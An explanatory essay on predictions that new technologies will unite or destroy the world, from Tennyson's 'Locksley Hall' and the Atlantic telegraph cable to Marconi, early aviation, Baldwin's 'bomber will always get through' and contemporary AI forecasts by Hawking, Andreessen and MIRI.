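# Predictions that new technologies will unite the world or destroy it, and what such predictions argue for

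## What is a two-sided prediction about a technology?

A two-sided prediction about a technology is a forecast that the technology will have an extremely good outcome, an extremely bad one, or one of the two depending on a choice. People have made such forecasts about the telegraph, the aeroplane, atomic energy and artificial intelligence (AI). One of the best known is in *Locksley Hall* (1842), a poem by the English poet Alfred Tennyson in which a young man remembers how he once looked into the future. First he saw merchant aircraft, their pilots "dropping down with costly bales". Then the nations fought in the sky, their "airy navies grappling in the central blue", and a "ghastly dew" rained from them. The fighting lasted until the peoples furled their flags in "the Parliament of man, the Federation of the world". Tennyson may have begun the poem as early as 1830, when people flew only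 in balloons.

The vision covers most of the subject in about a dozen lines. A machine that hardly exists yet will carry the world's trade and then be used in a terrible war, which will be followed by lasting peace. The young man never considers that aircraft might be useful and rather dangerous without greatly changing how nations govern themselves. He also doesn't explain why the war ends in a federation. He says only that the drums beat "till" they stop, so the reader has to decide whether the nations took fright, wore themselves out or lost to a single victor.

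This forecast is the speaker's, not Tennyson's own. Tennyson described the whole poem as representing "young life, its good side, its deficiencies, and its yearnings". In the sequel, *Locksley Hall Sixty Years After* (1886), the same speaker, now eighty, still glimpses a "warless" earth, but then thinks of the population outgrowing the harvest and asks "who can fancy warless men?" Tennyson added a note that the characters were imaginary. Some readers took the earlier lines as prophecy anyway. According to the poetry site Poeticous, the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote that Winston Churchill called the poem "the most wonderful of modern prophecies" and that Harry Truman carried the words in his wallet. If this second-hand account is right, the lines mattered to two heads of government, whether or not Tennyson believed them.

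### Four forms

Sometimes one speaker predicts both outcomes. In October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. In the transcript of his speech, published by the University of Cambridge with *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he hopes that AI will help to end disease and poverty, and warns that it could also end civilisation. Powerful AI, he concludes, "will be either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". He adds, "We do not yet know which." Hawking is uncertain whether the change will be good or bad, but confident that it will be enormous, since he allows only the two most extreme outcomes.

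Two rivals can also each predict one of the outcomes. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, in February 1923, and published it as *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1924). The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924), named after Daedalus's son in Greek myth, who learns to fly from his father and dies of his own rashness. Russell found Haldane's picture of science serving human happiness attractive, but his long experience of statesmen made him doubt it. He feared that science would instead serve "the power of dominant groups". But he did not dispute how much science could do, and credited it with most of the difference between his world and Queen Anne's. A reader of both might be unsure whether to hope or fear, but sure that science would transform everything, because neither man questioned that.

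In a third form, catastrophe comes first and unity follows, as in Tennyson's "Locksley Hall". Tennyson didn't explain how one leads to the other, but Russell did. He argued that new inventions keep raising the most efficient size for an organisation while the planet stays the same size, so eventually two rival groups contend for all of it and the winner sets up a single world organisation by force. Its rule would be "cruel and despotic" at first and soften once the rulers felt secure. Russell thought this the only solid hope, but in his last sentence he wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes British and American internationalists who looked for a gentler route. They hoped to keep the peace by placing the threatening machines themselves under a world body.

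Last, the outcome may depend on a choice people must make now. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said in 1945 that the peoples of the world must unite or perish. Ten years later Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and scholars signed the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), a warning about the hydrogen bomb. If people can remember their common humanity, they wrote, "the way lies open to a new Paradise"; if they cannot, "there lies before you the risk of universal death". An essay from the National WWII Museum, *Standing against "Universal Death"*, calls the line about Paradise the manifesto's "most brazenly utopian moment".

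Russell had used nearly the same ending in an earlier radio broadcast, "Man's Peril", but with a harsher alternative to Paradise: "nothing lies before you but universal death" (McMaster University reproduces the text in *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*). The 1955 manifesto described universal death only as a risk, and it stated that no expert called the worst results certain, only possible. Yet the choice it gave readers, to end war or risk the end of mankind, was as large as before.

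The forms overlap, and they are better for classifying sentences than people, since one person can use several. Russell, for example, has used three of the four. Hawking goes from predicting both outcomes to making the result depend on a choice when he adds that AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

### Optimism, panic and the two uses of a knife

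A purely optimistic prediction describes only the good outcome. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published on the website of his venture capital firm a16z, that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". The essay is not two-sided on its own, because it raises the possibility of ruin only to dismiss it. It does form a pair, roughly as Haldane and Russell did, with *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants an international ban on the most powerful AI. MIRI's staff expect human extinction to be the default result of such AI, writing that "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." Tennyson's sequence comes closest to optimism because it ends well, but it also includes the "ghastly dew" of aerial war, which a pure optimist would leave out.

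Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, by which he means a "social contagion" that persuades people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He counts electric lighting, cars and radio among the earlier targets. The term describes how a fear spreads, and it also implies that the fear is irrational, because in his account a panic is irrational by nature. Calling a prediction two-sided doesn't imply that it is irrational, and one calm person can make such a prediction. Two-sided predictions look most like panics when they present a choice between survival and ruin, because the speaker raises an alarm and wants something done at once. But the signatories of the 1955 manifesto also held out a Paradise, and they asked governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to find peaceful means of settling disputes. Andreessen also grants that a panic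 may start from a legitimate concern and inflate it, so showing that people are panicking doesn't show that they are wrong.

Saying that a tool has good and bad uses is a more modest claim. Near the end of *Icarus*, Russell says that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. The same is true of a kitchen knife, which nobody expects to decide the future of civilisation. To turn this claim into a two-sided prediction, a speaker has to add that the effects will be enormous and will not fall between the two extremes. Russell comes close to this within a page or two. He judges the purposes of the powerful to be mainly evil at present, and concludes that science "threatens to cause the destruction of our civilization".

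Hawking's speech is the easiest of the examples to mistake for the modest remark that AI has good and bad uses, because he lists benefits and dangers side by side. That remark leaves open the possibility that AI might turn out about as important as the railway, whereas his prediction that it will be the best or the worst thing ever to happen rules this out. The university's report of the evening says that Hawking also compared AI with the industrial revolution, which is hard to describe as either the best or the worst thing ever to happen.

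### The terms for what is at stake

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The 1955 manifesto contains the idea decades before the term came into use. Its signatories wrote that the world might recover in a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, but that a war with many hydrogen bombs could spread radioactive dust widely enough to end the human race. The loss of the three cities would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not an existential one, because people could recover from it. The definition also covers futures in which people survive but never recover. Russell's world government by force would be an example if its despotism never softened.

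Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability, unlike a program that only plays chess. There is no agreement on a more exact definition. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored from 0 to 100% using tests designed for people. A system with a poor memory might outperform people at most paid work, and so meet OpenAI's standard but fail the other. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families, based on the range of tasks, the ability to carry skill over to new tasks, a checklist of capabilities or a single underlying mechanism, and finds them all incomplete. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender,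 who quote the OpenAI charter in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), argue that the definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build AGI, or the mystique of a fringe ideology.

Because people use the term "AGI" loosely, they disagree about whether AGI is already here, which makes a forecast that it will bring abundance or ruin hard to check. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Picking a test does not quite settle the question either, because the score can depend on how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments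 without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. MIRI defines it slightly more narrowly, as an AI that can "substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's forecast of extinction is about superintelligence, so evidence that a system has reached AGI is relevant to it only with an argument about how AGI leads to superintelligence.

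Scholars of technology and society use a broader term, the sociotechnical imaginary. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) adopts Sheila Jasanoff's definition, which begins "Collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Unlike a prediction, which one person can make, an imaginary needs a group that shares it and institutions that keep it going. Jasanoff's wording also limits the term to futures that people want, although Oldenburg and Papyshev apply it to feared futures too. They compared a text by MIRI, a manifesto by Andreessen and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers concentrate on the harm that AI does to marginalised people. They found that all three treat AI as transformative and make the future depend on a radical intervention, whether global control, free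 markets or grassroots organising. Three texts are a small sample, and the description fits DAIR less well, because its researchers insist that people can simply decline to build a harmful system. Almost any programme of reform will also look like a turning point to the people who propose it.

### What a prediction does, and whether it is true

The rhetorical function of a statement is its effect on its audience's beliefs, priorities and actions, whether or not it is true and whatever the speaker intends. Listeners who accepted Hawking's two outcomes had a reason to think well of anyone working on which one would happen. Hawking drew that conclusion himself when he called the new centre's research "crucial to the future of our civilisation and of our species". We can describe this function accurately without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

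People often confuse four questions about a prediction. Checking whether it is true requires evidence about the technology and the world, and checking whether the speaker is sincere requires evidence about what the speaker believes. Finding out who benefits requires looking at money, standing and power. The fourth question is what the audience does, and commentators guess at this one most often. A transcript of Hawking's speech shows what he hoped his listeners would think, but only their later decisions about funding or law could show what they did.

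Russell and his fellow signatories thought hard about how their audience would react, but nothing in that suggests that Russell did not mean what he said. In a passage reproduced by McMaster University, he recalled that he had "assessed the response" to his broadcast before deciding on the next step, a statement that well-known scientists of both capitalist and communist convictions would be willing to sign. In the statement, the signatories promised to avoid any word that might appeal to one side more than the other. A man who believed that mankind might die out would have had every reason to choose his words with care.

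Andreessen uses American Prohibition to distinguish whether an argument is true, whether its supporters are sincere, and who benefits from it. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it. He writes that the Baptists of AI regulation may be sincere and even right, but that the bootleggers still get what they want, including regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. He says that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits, but he later impugns motives himself by describing professional AI safety researchers as "paid to be doomers". The same question applies to him, since his firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain if his optimism prevails, but neither side's income is evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

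Hype, the word that most often conflates the four questions, is publicity that exaggerates what a technology can do or how soon it will do it. The media scholar Devon Powers (2012), in *Notes on Hype*, defines it as anticipation that builds as promotion circulates and ends in "a crisis of value", when the thing cannot deliver what the publicity promised. Because her definition includes disappointment, one can be certain that something was hype only afterwards. She also observes that calling something hype is an argument about a fraud and about what other people believe. The accuser implies that the claim is false, that the speaker is selling something and that the public has fallen for it, and each of these needs its own evidence. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the word criti-hype for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Powers's account seems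 to leave out such warnings, because it describes hype as starting out as favourable publicity.

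## Why did people expect the telegraph to end war?

The electric telegraph sends messages along a wire as pulses of current. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone in Britain and Samuel Morse in the United States demonstrated it in 1837. By the early 1850s wires were joining countries as well as cities, but news between Europe and America still went by ship and took weeks. People who expected the telegraph to end war argued, roughly, that nations fought because they misunderstood each other, and that they misunderstood each other because news and explanations travelled slowly. If messages arrived at once, the misunderstandings would be cleared up before fighting began.

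The Earl of Carlisle gave most of the argument in 1857, when he asked "what excuse could there be for war" once "the full explanation" could cross the Atlantic faster than lightning. Yakup Bektaş (2011), who quotes him in *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph*, remarks that Carlisle spoke as if slow communication caused all wars. The American minister Ezra Stiles Gannett went further in a discourse on the Atlantic telegraph, claiming that "Men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another," although members of the same family sometimes do.

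The prediction that the telegraph would end war relied too heavily on the idea that wars come from misunderstanding. Some do, and a prompt explanation might prevent them. But in 1858 Americans were in their third year of bloodshed in Kansas over slavery, and each side knew fairly well what the other wanted. Learning an enemy's aims sooner can even be a reason to fight.

Misunderstanding also has causes other than slow communication. In *When Old Technologies Were New*, Carolyn Marvin (1988) studied what electrical experts and popular science writers of the late nineteenth century expected from new media, and found that they acknowledged only physical barriers between cultures. They assumed that the people at the other end of the wire would be like themselves, or anxious to learn from them. One of her examples is the British telegraph line across Persia. Its operators knew colleagues up to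 two thousand miles away whom they had never met. A lone Englishman at a remote station wanted to hear only about what the Europeans in Tehran were doing, and the line did little to acquaint him with Persians.

Even where slow messages do cause trouble, fast ones can also be used to wage war, since a telegraph carries an order to attack as quickly as an apology. Carlisle's audience had recent evidence of this, because armies had used field telegraphs in the Crimean War, which had ended the year before.

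### The Atlantic cable

Morse made this forecast at a dinner in his honour in London in October 1856. He called the telegraph "a benevolent project" that would bind all nations together. For its motto, he proposed changing the American *E Pluribus Unum* ("out of many, one") to *E Omnibus Unum*, which he took to mean "universal union". He predicted that the wires would lead to the "annexation" of America, and then the whole world, to Europe, without making any nation jealous.

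Morse also told his listeners that the telegraph could spread only through "a union of all", and that national or personal selfishness must not hold it up. Bektaş points out that this reverses the usual claim that the telegraph would serve peace, because it gives nations a duty to serve the telegraph. The argument is also circular, since if nations must put aside their jealousies before the network can grow, the network can hardly be what cures them. As rhetoric, it was very useful to an inventor with rivals, because he could present anyone who quarrelled over patents or routes as an obstacle to world peace.

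The following August, Carlisle, the Lord Lieutenant of Ireland, came to the island of Valentia to see off the ships that would try to lay a cable from there to Newfoundland. Henry Field prints his speeches in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. At a public breakfast, Carlisle asked those present to pledge themselves to "eternal peace between the Old World and the New". On the beach, after helping to haul the cable ashore, he said that it would also serve purposes "of trade, of national policy, and of empire". He evidently saw no conflict between these and peace. He was more careful about the engineering, and warned that early failure was "the law and condition" of final success. The crew had laid about 335 miles of cable when the engineer braked it too hard and it snapped.

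The ships tried again in June 1858 and failed. On their next attempt they met in mid-ocean, joined their two halves of the cable and steamed apart. Both ends reached land on 5 August. New York celebrated with fireworks that destroyed the cupola of City Hall. The newspaper of the Oneida Community, a Christian communist group in New York State that believed people could reach moral perfection in their lifetimes, ran the headline "NO MORE DISTANCE! NO MORE WAR!" President James Buchanan telegraphed Queen Victoria that Providence meant the cable to spread religion, civilisation, liberty and law.

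Queen Victoria's 98-word message to President Buchanan had taken more than sixteen hours to arrive, a rate of about six words an hour. The first news sent by the cable was of peace with China, and the New York papers were struck by the coincidence. *Yesterday's Great News*, a newspaper editorial of August 1858, collected their reactions. The *Herald* expected the whole face of the moral world to change, and gave the example of merchants who could now resume buying tea and silk. The *Tribune* estimated that the cable company would make a profit of 20 per cent or more a year. *Yesterday's Great News* itself estimated that the cable could carry two words a minute, and accused the journalists who had doubted it of "owlish old-fogyism".

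The cable stopped working shortly afterwards. *Making a World for America* (Jenna Supp-Montgomerie, 2013) describes the evening of 1 September, when cities along the east coast were holding jubilees. A judge in Philadelphia called the cable God's "last great blessing" to the world. Cyrus Field, the cable's chief promoter, was at a banquet in New York when one of the last messages reached him, too garbled to read. The engineers had used such high voltages that the insulation melted, and the signal failed 23 days after the first message.

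The cable worked for only three weeks before it failed, which was too short a time to test the idea that instant communication ends war. The wars of the time are better evidence. Supp-Montgomerie lists dozens of conflicts in the 1850s, including several between the United States Army and Native Americans. Her list also includes the Second Opium War in China, which by her dates lasted until 1860. The cable's first news was of peace in that war, but the fighting resumed, and getting the news early did nothing to prevent that.

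Another cable broke in 1865, and in July 1866 the steamship *Great Eastern* laid one that kept working. By then the United States had been through four years of civil war. John Picker (2013), in *Threads across the Ocean*, notes that much of the verse and prose from 1858 reappeared in 1866 with slight variations. Supp-Montgomerie attributes this persistence to the way Americans spoke of the united world as both already here and still to come, so that they could count each breakdown as a step towards it. This explains the years of broken cables well, but it is harder to apply to the decades after 1866, when the Atlantic cable worked and wars continued.

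### An argument against an Irish parliament

In July 1887 officials, engineers and businessmen met in London to celebrate the telegraph's fiftieth anniversary. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, spoke on behalf of science. He had made crucial improvements to undersea telegraphy and been knighted for his work on the Atlantic cable. He said that people in Dublin could now send their complaints to London at 462 words a minute, and that this showed the "utter scientific absurdity" of any sentimental need for a separate parliament in Ireland.

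This was the most contentious question in British politics. A year earlier the Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, had tried and failed to pass a bill giving Ireland limited self-government, or Home Rule, splitting his party. Thomson, born in Ireland and until then a strong Liberal, joined those who broke away. According to the biographers Bektaş cites, he feared that Home Rule would return Ireland to internal strife, and he saw the Empire as above religious and national divisions.

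An opponent could answer those arguments, but the 462 words a minute were not really an argument. Supporters of Home Rule wanted Irish people to decide Irish matters, and a faster telegraph only let London learn sooner what they wanted. Like Carlisle, Thomson mistook a conflict over power for a problem of slow communication. But he also presented a political opinion as a technical finding when he said that he would have failed in his duty "speaking for science" if he had left the point out. Nothing suggests that he was insincere, and he campaigned against Home Rule for the rest of his life.

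Gladstone, on the other side, also believed that technology was uniting mankind. He said that each train crossing a frontier "weaves the web of the human federation". The two men shared this belief but disagreed completely about Ireland, so the belief did not decide the question for either of them.

John Pender, the cotton merchant who had become the leading owner of undersea cables, told the same meeting that there were now 115,000 miles of them. He quoted Byron's line "Survey our Empire, and behold our Home", and said that the telegraph had made the world as nearly as possible "one common country", by which he fairly clearly meant Britain. Picker reports that Cyrus Field had similarly offered his investors "the unity of the 'Anglo-Saxon race'". Marvin calls this way of thinking "cognitive imperialism", because the writers she studied imagined a harmonious world in which everybody else had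 adopted their culture, an outcome those other people might have seen as a defeat.

### Promoters and believers

Historians disagree about why people made these forecasts. Ben Marsden and Crosbie Smith argue that advocates of the telegraph issued "manifestos of promise", which described future uses of an unproven technology to build confidence in both the technology and its advocates. Graeme Gooday, writing about electricity in the home between 1880 and 1914, treats such forecasts as self-fulfilling prophecies, which would come true if enough people believed and acted on them. Bektaş, who describes both views, accepts that promotion was one reason for the forecasts but doubts that it was the only one.

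The history of the Atlantic cable strongly supports Marsden and Smith. After the cable broke in 1857, the company needed new capital, but the public was reluctant to invest. Field writes that its promoters learned "how great an element of success in all public enterprises is public confidence". In 1865 the company took William Howard Russell, a reporter for *The Times*, on the expedition as its official narrator. In his book about the voyage, Russell praised Carlisle's speech for showing the value of the telegraph as "conservator of peace".

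In *The Transatlantic Telegraphs and the Class of 1866*, Simone Müller (2010) shows that after the cable worked, its founders went on promoting themselves through banquets, memoirs and official histories as the only people fit to run such projects. This helped them because investors wanted a company they could trust, and at least two new Atlantic cable companies founded in 1872 never got beyond planning. But she also finds that some of the group mainly wanted better trade, some hoped for international goodwill, and others were fascinated by the technology.

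Bektaş challenges the purely commercial explanation by citing people who had no money at stake. His chief example is Edward Copleston, a bishop who saw Wheatstone's demonstrations in 1840 and wrote in his diary that he had hardly slept. Copleston thought electricity would "work incalculable change in human affairs". He was writing in a diary, so he probably wasn't trying to sell anything. But he predicted only enormous change, not peace, and he had just come from a demonstration by one of the inventors. The Oneida Community supports Bektaş's argument better, because its members did announce the end of war, and they did so for religious reasons.

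The two sides are partly answering different questions. A promoter may repeat a forecast because it brings in money, even if he also believes it, while his listeners may believe it for other reasons. Gooday's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy fits the prediction of a working cable better than the prediction of peace. If enough people believed in the cable, they would buy shares and the company could pay for another attempt, but their investment could not make the cable end war.

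### What people did with the wires

Henry David Thoreau questioned such hopes in *Walden* (1854), before anyone had tried to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. He called inventions such as the telegraph "improved means to an unimproved end". Americans were in a hurry to build a line from Maine to Texas, he wrote, but people in the two states might have nothing important to say to each other. He expected that the first news to reach America through a tunnel under the Atlantic would be that Princess Adelaide had the whooping cough.

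Thoreau's point was that sending a message faster does not make it wiser or kinder. Gannett, though enthusiastic about the telegraph, half agreed. He doubted that it would strengthen faith or virtue, and observed that knowledge "is often a cause of increased vice and misery". But Thoreau was predicting trivial news, such as gossip about a princess's cough, which does not start wars. How the telegraph could serve conflict depended on who used it.

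In at least one case, the telegraph helped a government banish a man who preached the kind of universal brotherhood it was expected to bring. The Ottoman Empire took up the telegraph after the Crimean War, and by the late 1870s it had one of the largest networks in the world. In 1874 an American missionary in Beirut wrote that the telegraph let Constantinople "move the whole empire like a machine". He gave the example of a Persian named Bakir, who claimed to have found a compromise religion on which Muslims, Christians and Jews could unite. Somebody reported Bakir by telegraph, and the government banished him.

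Sultan Abdülhamid II had a telegraph office in his palace, where his spies sent their reports, and he could dismiss or arrest a governor almost at once. The Young Turks, who opposed him and ended his reign in 1909, relied on the same network to organise, and one of their leaders, Talat Pasha, had started out as a telegraph clerk. Bektaş also describes the telegraph as a key instrument in organising the Armenian massacres of 1915. In India, the telegraph strengthened British rule and later carried news that encouraged nationalists.

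None of this shows that the telegraph made the world more violent. Bektaş thinks it is hard to tell whether electric communication hastened or delayed the great wars, and says that each war needs separate study. He also credits the telegraph with a more modest kind of unity. Lines that crossed borders needed common rules, and in 1865 governments founded the International Telegraph Union, often considered the first modern intergovernmental institution. This agreement about telegrams was useful, though it fell short of the world federation some people had hoped for.

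### Marconi and the wireless era

People made similar predictions about the technologies that followed the wired telegraph. In 1904 the inventor Nikola Tesla expected wireless to help maintain "peaceful relations", and in 1929 Henry Ford had the same hope for the aeroplane and radio. Guglielmo Marconi, the pioneer of wireless telegraphy, went furthest, saying that the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous".

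Marconi made the remark in an interview for Ivan Narodny's article *Marconi's Plans for the World*, published in *Technical World Magazine* in October 1912. He predicted that within two generations people would send power, heat and light without wires, and even fertilise fields that way. Governments would own the sources of power, the great corporations would disappear, and a "semi-socialistic state" would follow, although he was not a socialist himself. The remark about war comes straight after this. He never explains it, but the context suggests that he thought plenty and public ownership would leave nothing worth fighting for. He doesn't mention nations understanding each other better, so the remark resembles Carlisle's argument only when read out of context.

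Marconi also had a business to promote. In the same interview he complained that the owners of $400 million worth of cables were making trouble for him, and promised to send a word across the Atlantic for two or three cents instead of 25. He later listed "possibly, for military purposes" among the uses of wireless energy, which seems inconsistent with his prediction that war would soon become impossible. His words come from Narodny's account, and Narodny said he listened "enraptured". *Marconi as a Prophet*, a newspaper report from the following month, said that Marconi hated being interviewed and seldom volunteered information.

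Five years later the United States was at war and Marconi was there on an official visit. In another interview, *Send the Wireless Men Abroad Immediately* (1917), he urged American radio amateurs to begin military training at once. He can't be faulted for changing his mind in wartime, but he had predicted that wireless would make war ridiculous within two generations. The First World War began within two years of that prediction, and both sides used wireless in it.

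### A mostly one-sided forecast

Hardly any of these people predicted that the telegraph would bring catastrophe. Morse and Carlisle promised peace, and nobody of similar standing answered them with a forecast of ruin, as Russell later answered Haldane. Thoreau expected gossip and idle minds. Alonzo Jackman, an American professor who proposed an Atlantic telegraph in 1846, did worry about "contaminations" from foreigners, but he thought the telegraph would protect people from these by letting them talk without meeting. The journal of the American telegraphers' union printed "Is it not a feat sublime?" on its front page. Historians use the term "technological sublime" for a mixture of awe and terror at powerful machines, but the response to the telegraph was mostly awe.

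Bektaş set out to study optimistic predictions, so a search for gloomy ones might turn up more. Still, the telegraph is a poor fit for the claim that every important new technology attracts predictions of both salvation and doom. A likely reason is that a telegraph cannot hurt anyone by itself. It can carry an order to burn a city, but someone else has to set the fire. Gannett did ask whether instant news might be too much excitement for "the brain and heart of the world". He answered "Perhaps so", but added that the excess would "not be fatal".

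## Why were aircraft expected both to unite nations and to destroy cities?

People hoped that aircraft would draw nations together because they flew over frontiers. But aircraft could also fly over walls and armies and, unlike the telegraph, attack a city directly, so people feared for their cities. Often the same person expected both. The title of Zaidi's 2011 article, *'Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization'*, includes both predictions.

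The fear that aircraft would destroy cities arose long before anyone could fly. In 1670 Francesco Lana de Terzi, an Italian Jesuit, described a flying ship held up by hollow globes with no air in them. He thought God would never let it work because of the "many consequencies which may disturb the Civil Government of men" (in Robert Hooke's English translation). No city would be safe, he argued, since the ship could stop overhead and lower soldiers into it. Its crew could also drop fireballs on castles and ships while staying too high to be shot at. Hooke communicated a *Latin translation of Lana's Prodromo Cap 6* (1679) to the Royal Society, which heard it over two meetings. The ship could not have flown, because the pressure of the outside air would have crushed any globes light enough to float.

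Benjamin Franklin imagined a similar invasion and drew a hopeful conclusion. He was an American diplomat near Paris when balloons first carried people. In a letter of January 1784, printed with his *Experiments with Balloons, 1783*, he estimated that five thousand balloons, each lifting two men, would cost no more than five ships of the line, the large warships of the day. No prince could afford to post troops everywhere that ten thousand men might land, so balloons might perhaps convince "sovereigns of the folly of wars".

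Franklin's calculation ignores the wind. The balloonists he watched could rise by dropping sand and sink by letting out gas, but they couldn't steer. His political argument is even weaker, because his conclusion follows only if every king thinks of himself as the victim of an invasion. If invasion is cheap and defence hopeless, an ambitious king may decide to invade first.

### The superweapon argument

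Franklin was making a mild version of the superweapon argument, the claim that a weapon is so terrible that it will make war impossible. Alfred Nobel, who had grown rich from dynamite, made a starker version in 1892, when the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner visited him in Zurich after a peace congress. According to her memoirs, she remarked that dynamite factories were less innocent than silk mills, and Nobel replied that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. Once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second, he said, probably "all civilized nations will recoil with horror and disband their troops".

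Nobel assumed, without saying so, that states respond to horror by abstaining. They might instead build more of the weapon, or hope to use it first. Even a horrified government would hesitate to disband its army until it trusted its neighbours to do the same. Nobel may have seen this problem himself, because a few months later he wrote to Suttner that all states should agree to turn against the first aggressor. States would have to enforce that agreement, and supporters of an international air force proposed a similar plan forty years later.

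Orville Wright also expected his invention to end war, for a different reason. In a letter of June 1917, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, he recalled that he and his brother Wilbur had thought the aeroplane would make further wars "practically impossible" because pilots would see an army gathering and surprise attacks would fail. They believed no country would attack an equal if it could win only by wearing the enemy down. The French Peace Society had given the brothers medals for this.

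By the time he wrote the letter, Wright believed that the military half of his prediction had come true, since each side knew exactly what the other was doing and neither could win. The war continued anyway. He had still told *Harper's* that spring, in an interview quoted by HistoryNet, that the aeroplane would tend "to make war impossible". In August 1946, in a letter quoted by Mayday Magazine, he wondered whether even the aeroplane and the atomic bomb together could prevent war, since ambitious rulers would sacrifice all their people for "a little personal fame".

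The First World War is strong evidence against the idea that horror leads to restraint. The British politician Stanley Baldwin later reminded Parliament of the outcry when the enemy first used gas, and added that "it was not long before we used it". The same thing happened with the bombing of towns. The war did not test the exact condition Nobel had set, because no weapon could annihilate an army corps in a second, and armies died slowly enough for governments to replace them. But governments did not recoil as weapons became more terrible.

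### Wells, Ford and American enthusiasm for flight

H. G. Wells imagined a stalemate in the air much as Wright did, but thought it would make war endless, because aircraft could wreck a city without being able to hold it. In his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), German airships bomb New York into surrender. They carry too few men to occupy the city, and when its people go on fighting, the airships bomb them again. Other powers join the war, and banks, food supplies and finally civilisation collapse.

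Wells also imagined aircraft saving the world. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), airmen rebuild civilisation after another terrible war, and their control of transport grows into a benevolent Air Dictatorship. Rudyard Kipling had already invented an Aerial Board of Control that rules the world of 2150, in a 1912 story with the motto "Transportation is Civilisation. Democracy is Disease." In both stories, the people who control the aircraft unite the world by ruling it.

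Many Americans were more optimistic. The historian Joseph Corn calls their faith in flight "the winged gospel", and describes people who expected the aeroplane to bring peace and democracy much as believers await a saviour. Henry Ford, whose company was then building airliners, used similar language. The first chapter of *My philosophy of industry* (Ford and Faurote, 1929) is titled "Machinery, the new messiah". Ford wrote that national boundaries did not confine the aeroplane and the radio, and he expected them to create complete understanding across the world and eventually a United States of the World. But governments still care a great deal about who flies over their frontiers.

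Aircraft put distant cities within reach of both trade and bombing, and two maps printed in *Fortune* magazine during the Second World War show how this could suggest either hope or danger. Design Museum Den Bosch's *One World* (2023) describes a 1943 American Airlines map that reduces destinations to dots, as if borders no longer mattered. Richard Edes Harrison's 1942 map, *One World, One War*, places the northern continents close together to present the United States as the hub of both trade and security.

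Promoters understood that such hopes could help them win political support. *The International Aeronautical Foundation, (I.A.F.)*, an American text of about 1923, says that people become "mildly interested" when they hear that aviation will increase happiness and civilisation, and that the press will then push the government to pass helpful laws. But it says that before people give a dollar, they want to know that flying is safe and pays dividends.

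### The bomber will always get through

After German aircraft bombed British towns in the First World War, military writers developed a theory of what a larger attack could do. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) calls it the theory of the knock-out blow. Believers thought that Britain might collapse within days or weeks, with civilian casualties perhaps in the millions. The theory's best-known British promoter, Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, described in *The Times* in March 1922 how thousands of bombers would strike the great cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. He wanted the government to subsidise airlines, whose aircraft could serve as bombers in a war.

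Baldwin, a former prime minister who still led the Conservative Party, gave the theory its slogan on 10 November 1932. He told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed. "The bomber will always get through," he said. He argued that the sky around a town consists of sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, and that no country could put up enough fighters to find bombers in a hundred cubic miles of cloud. The only defence, he said, was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy". Holman has transcribed the whole speech on his website, Airminded (2007).

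Baldwin was less hopeless than his famous lines suggest. He dismissed treaties against bombing because he thought anyone facing defeat would use any weapon available. He would have liked to abolish air forces, but airliners could be turned into bombers, so nations would first have to find a way to control civil aviation. He also knew of at least three inventions proposed during the First World War but never used. He thought the bomber might go unused too, if young men's consciences ruled it out in the same way. If they didn't, he said, young men would be to blame when the next war wiped out European civilisation.

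The Spectator (1932) judged the speech "a psychological triumph" but found its practical argument unresolved, and pointed out that the responsibility lay with Baldwin and his colleagues, not with the young. The government did little to follow it up. In March 1933, Baldwin explained that Britain had proposed only to examine whether international control was practicable, and that such control must not hamper the growth of aviation (Hansard, 1933).

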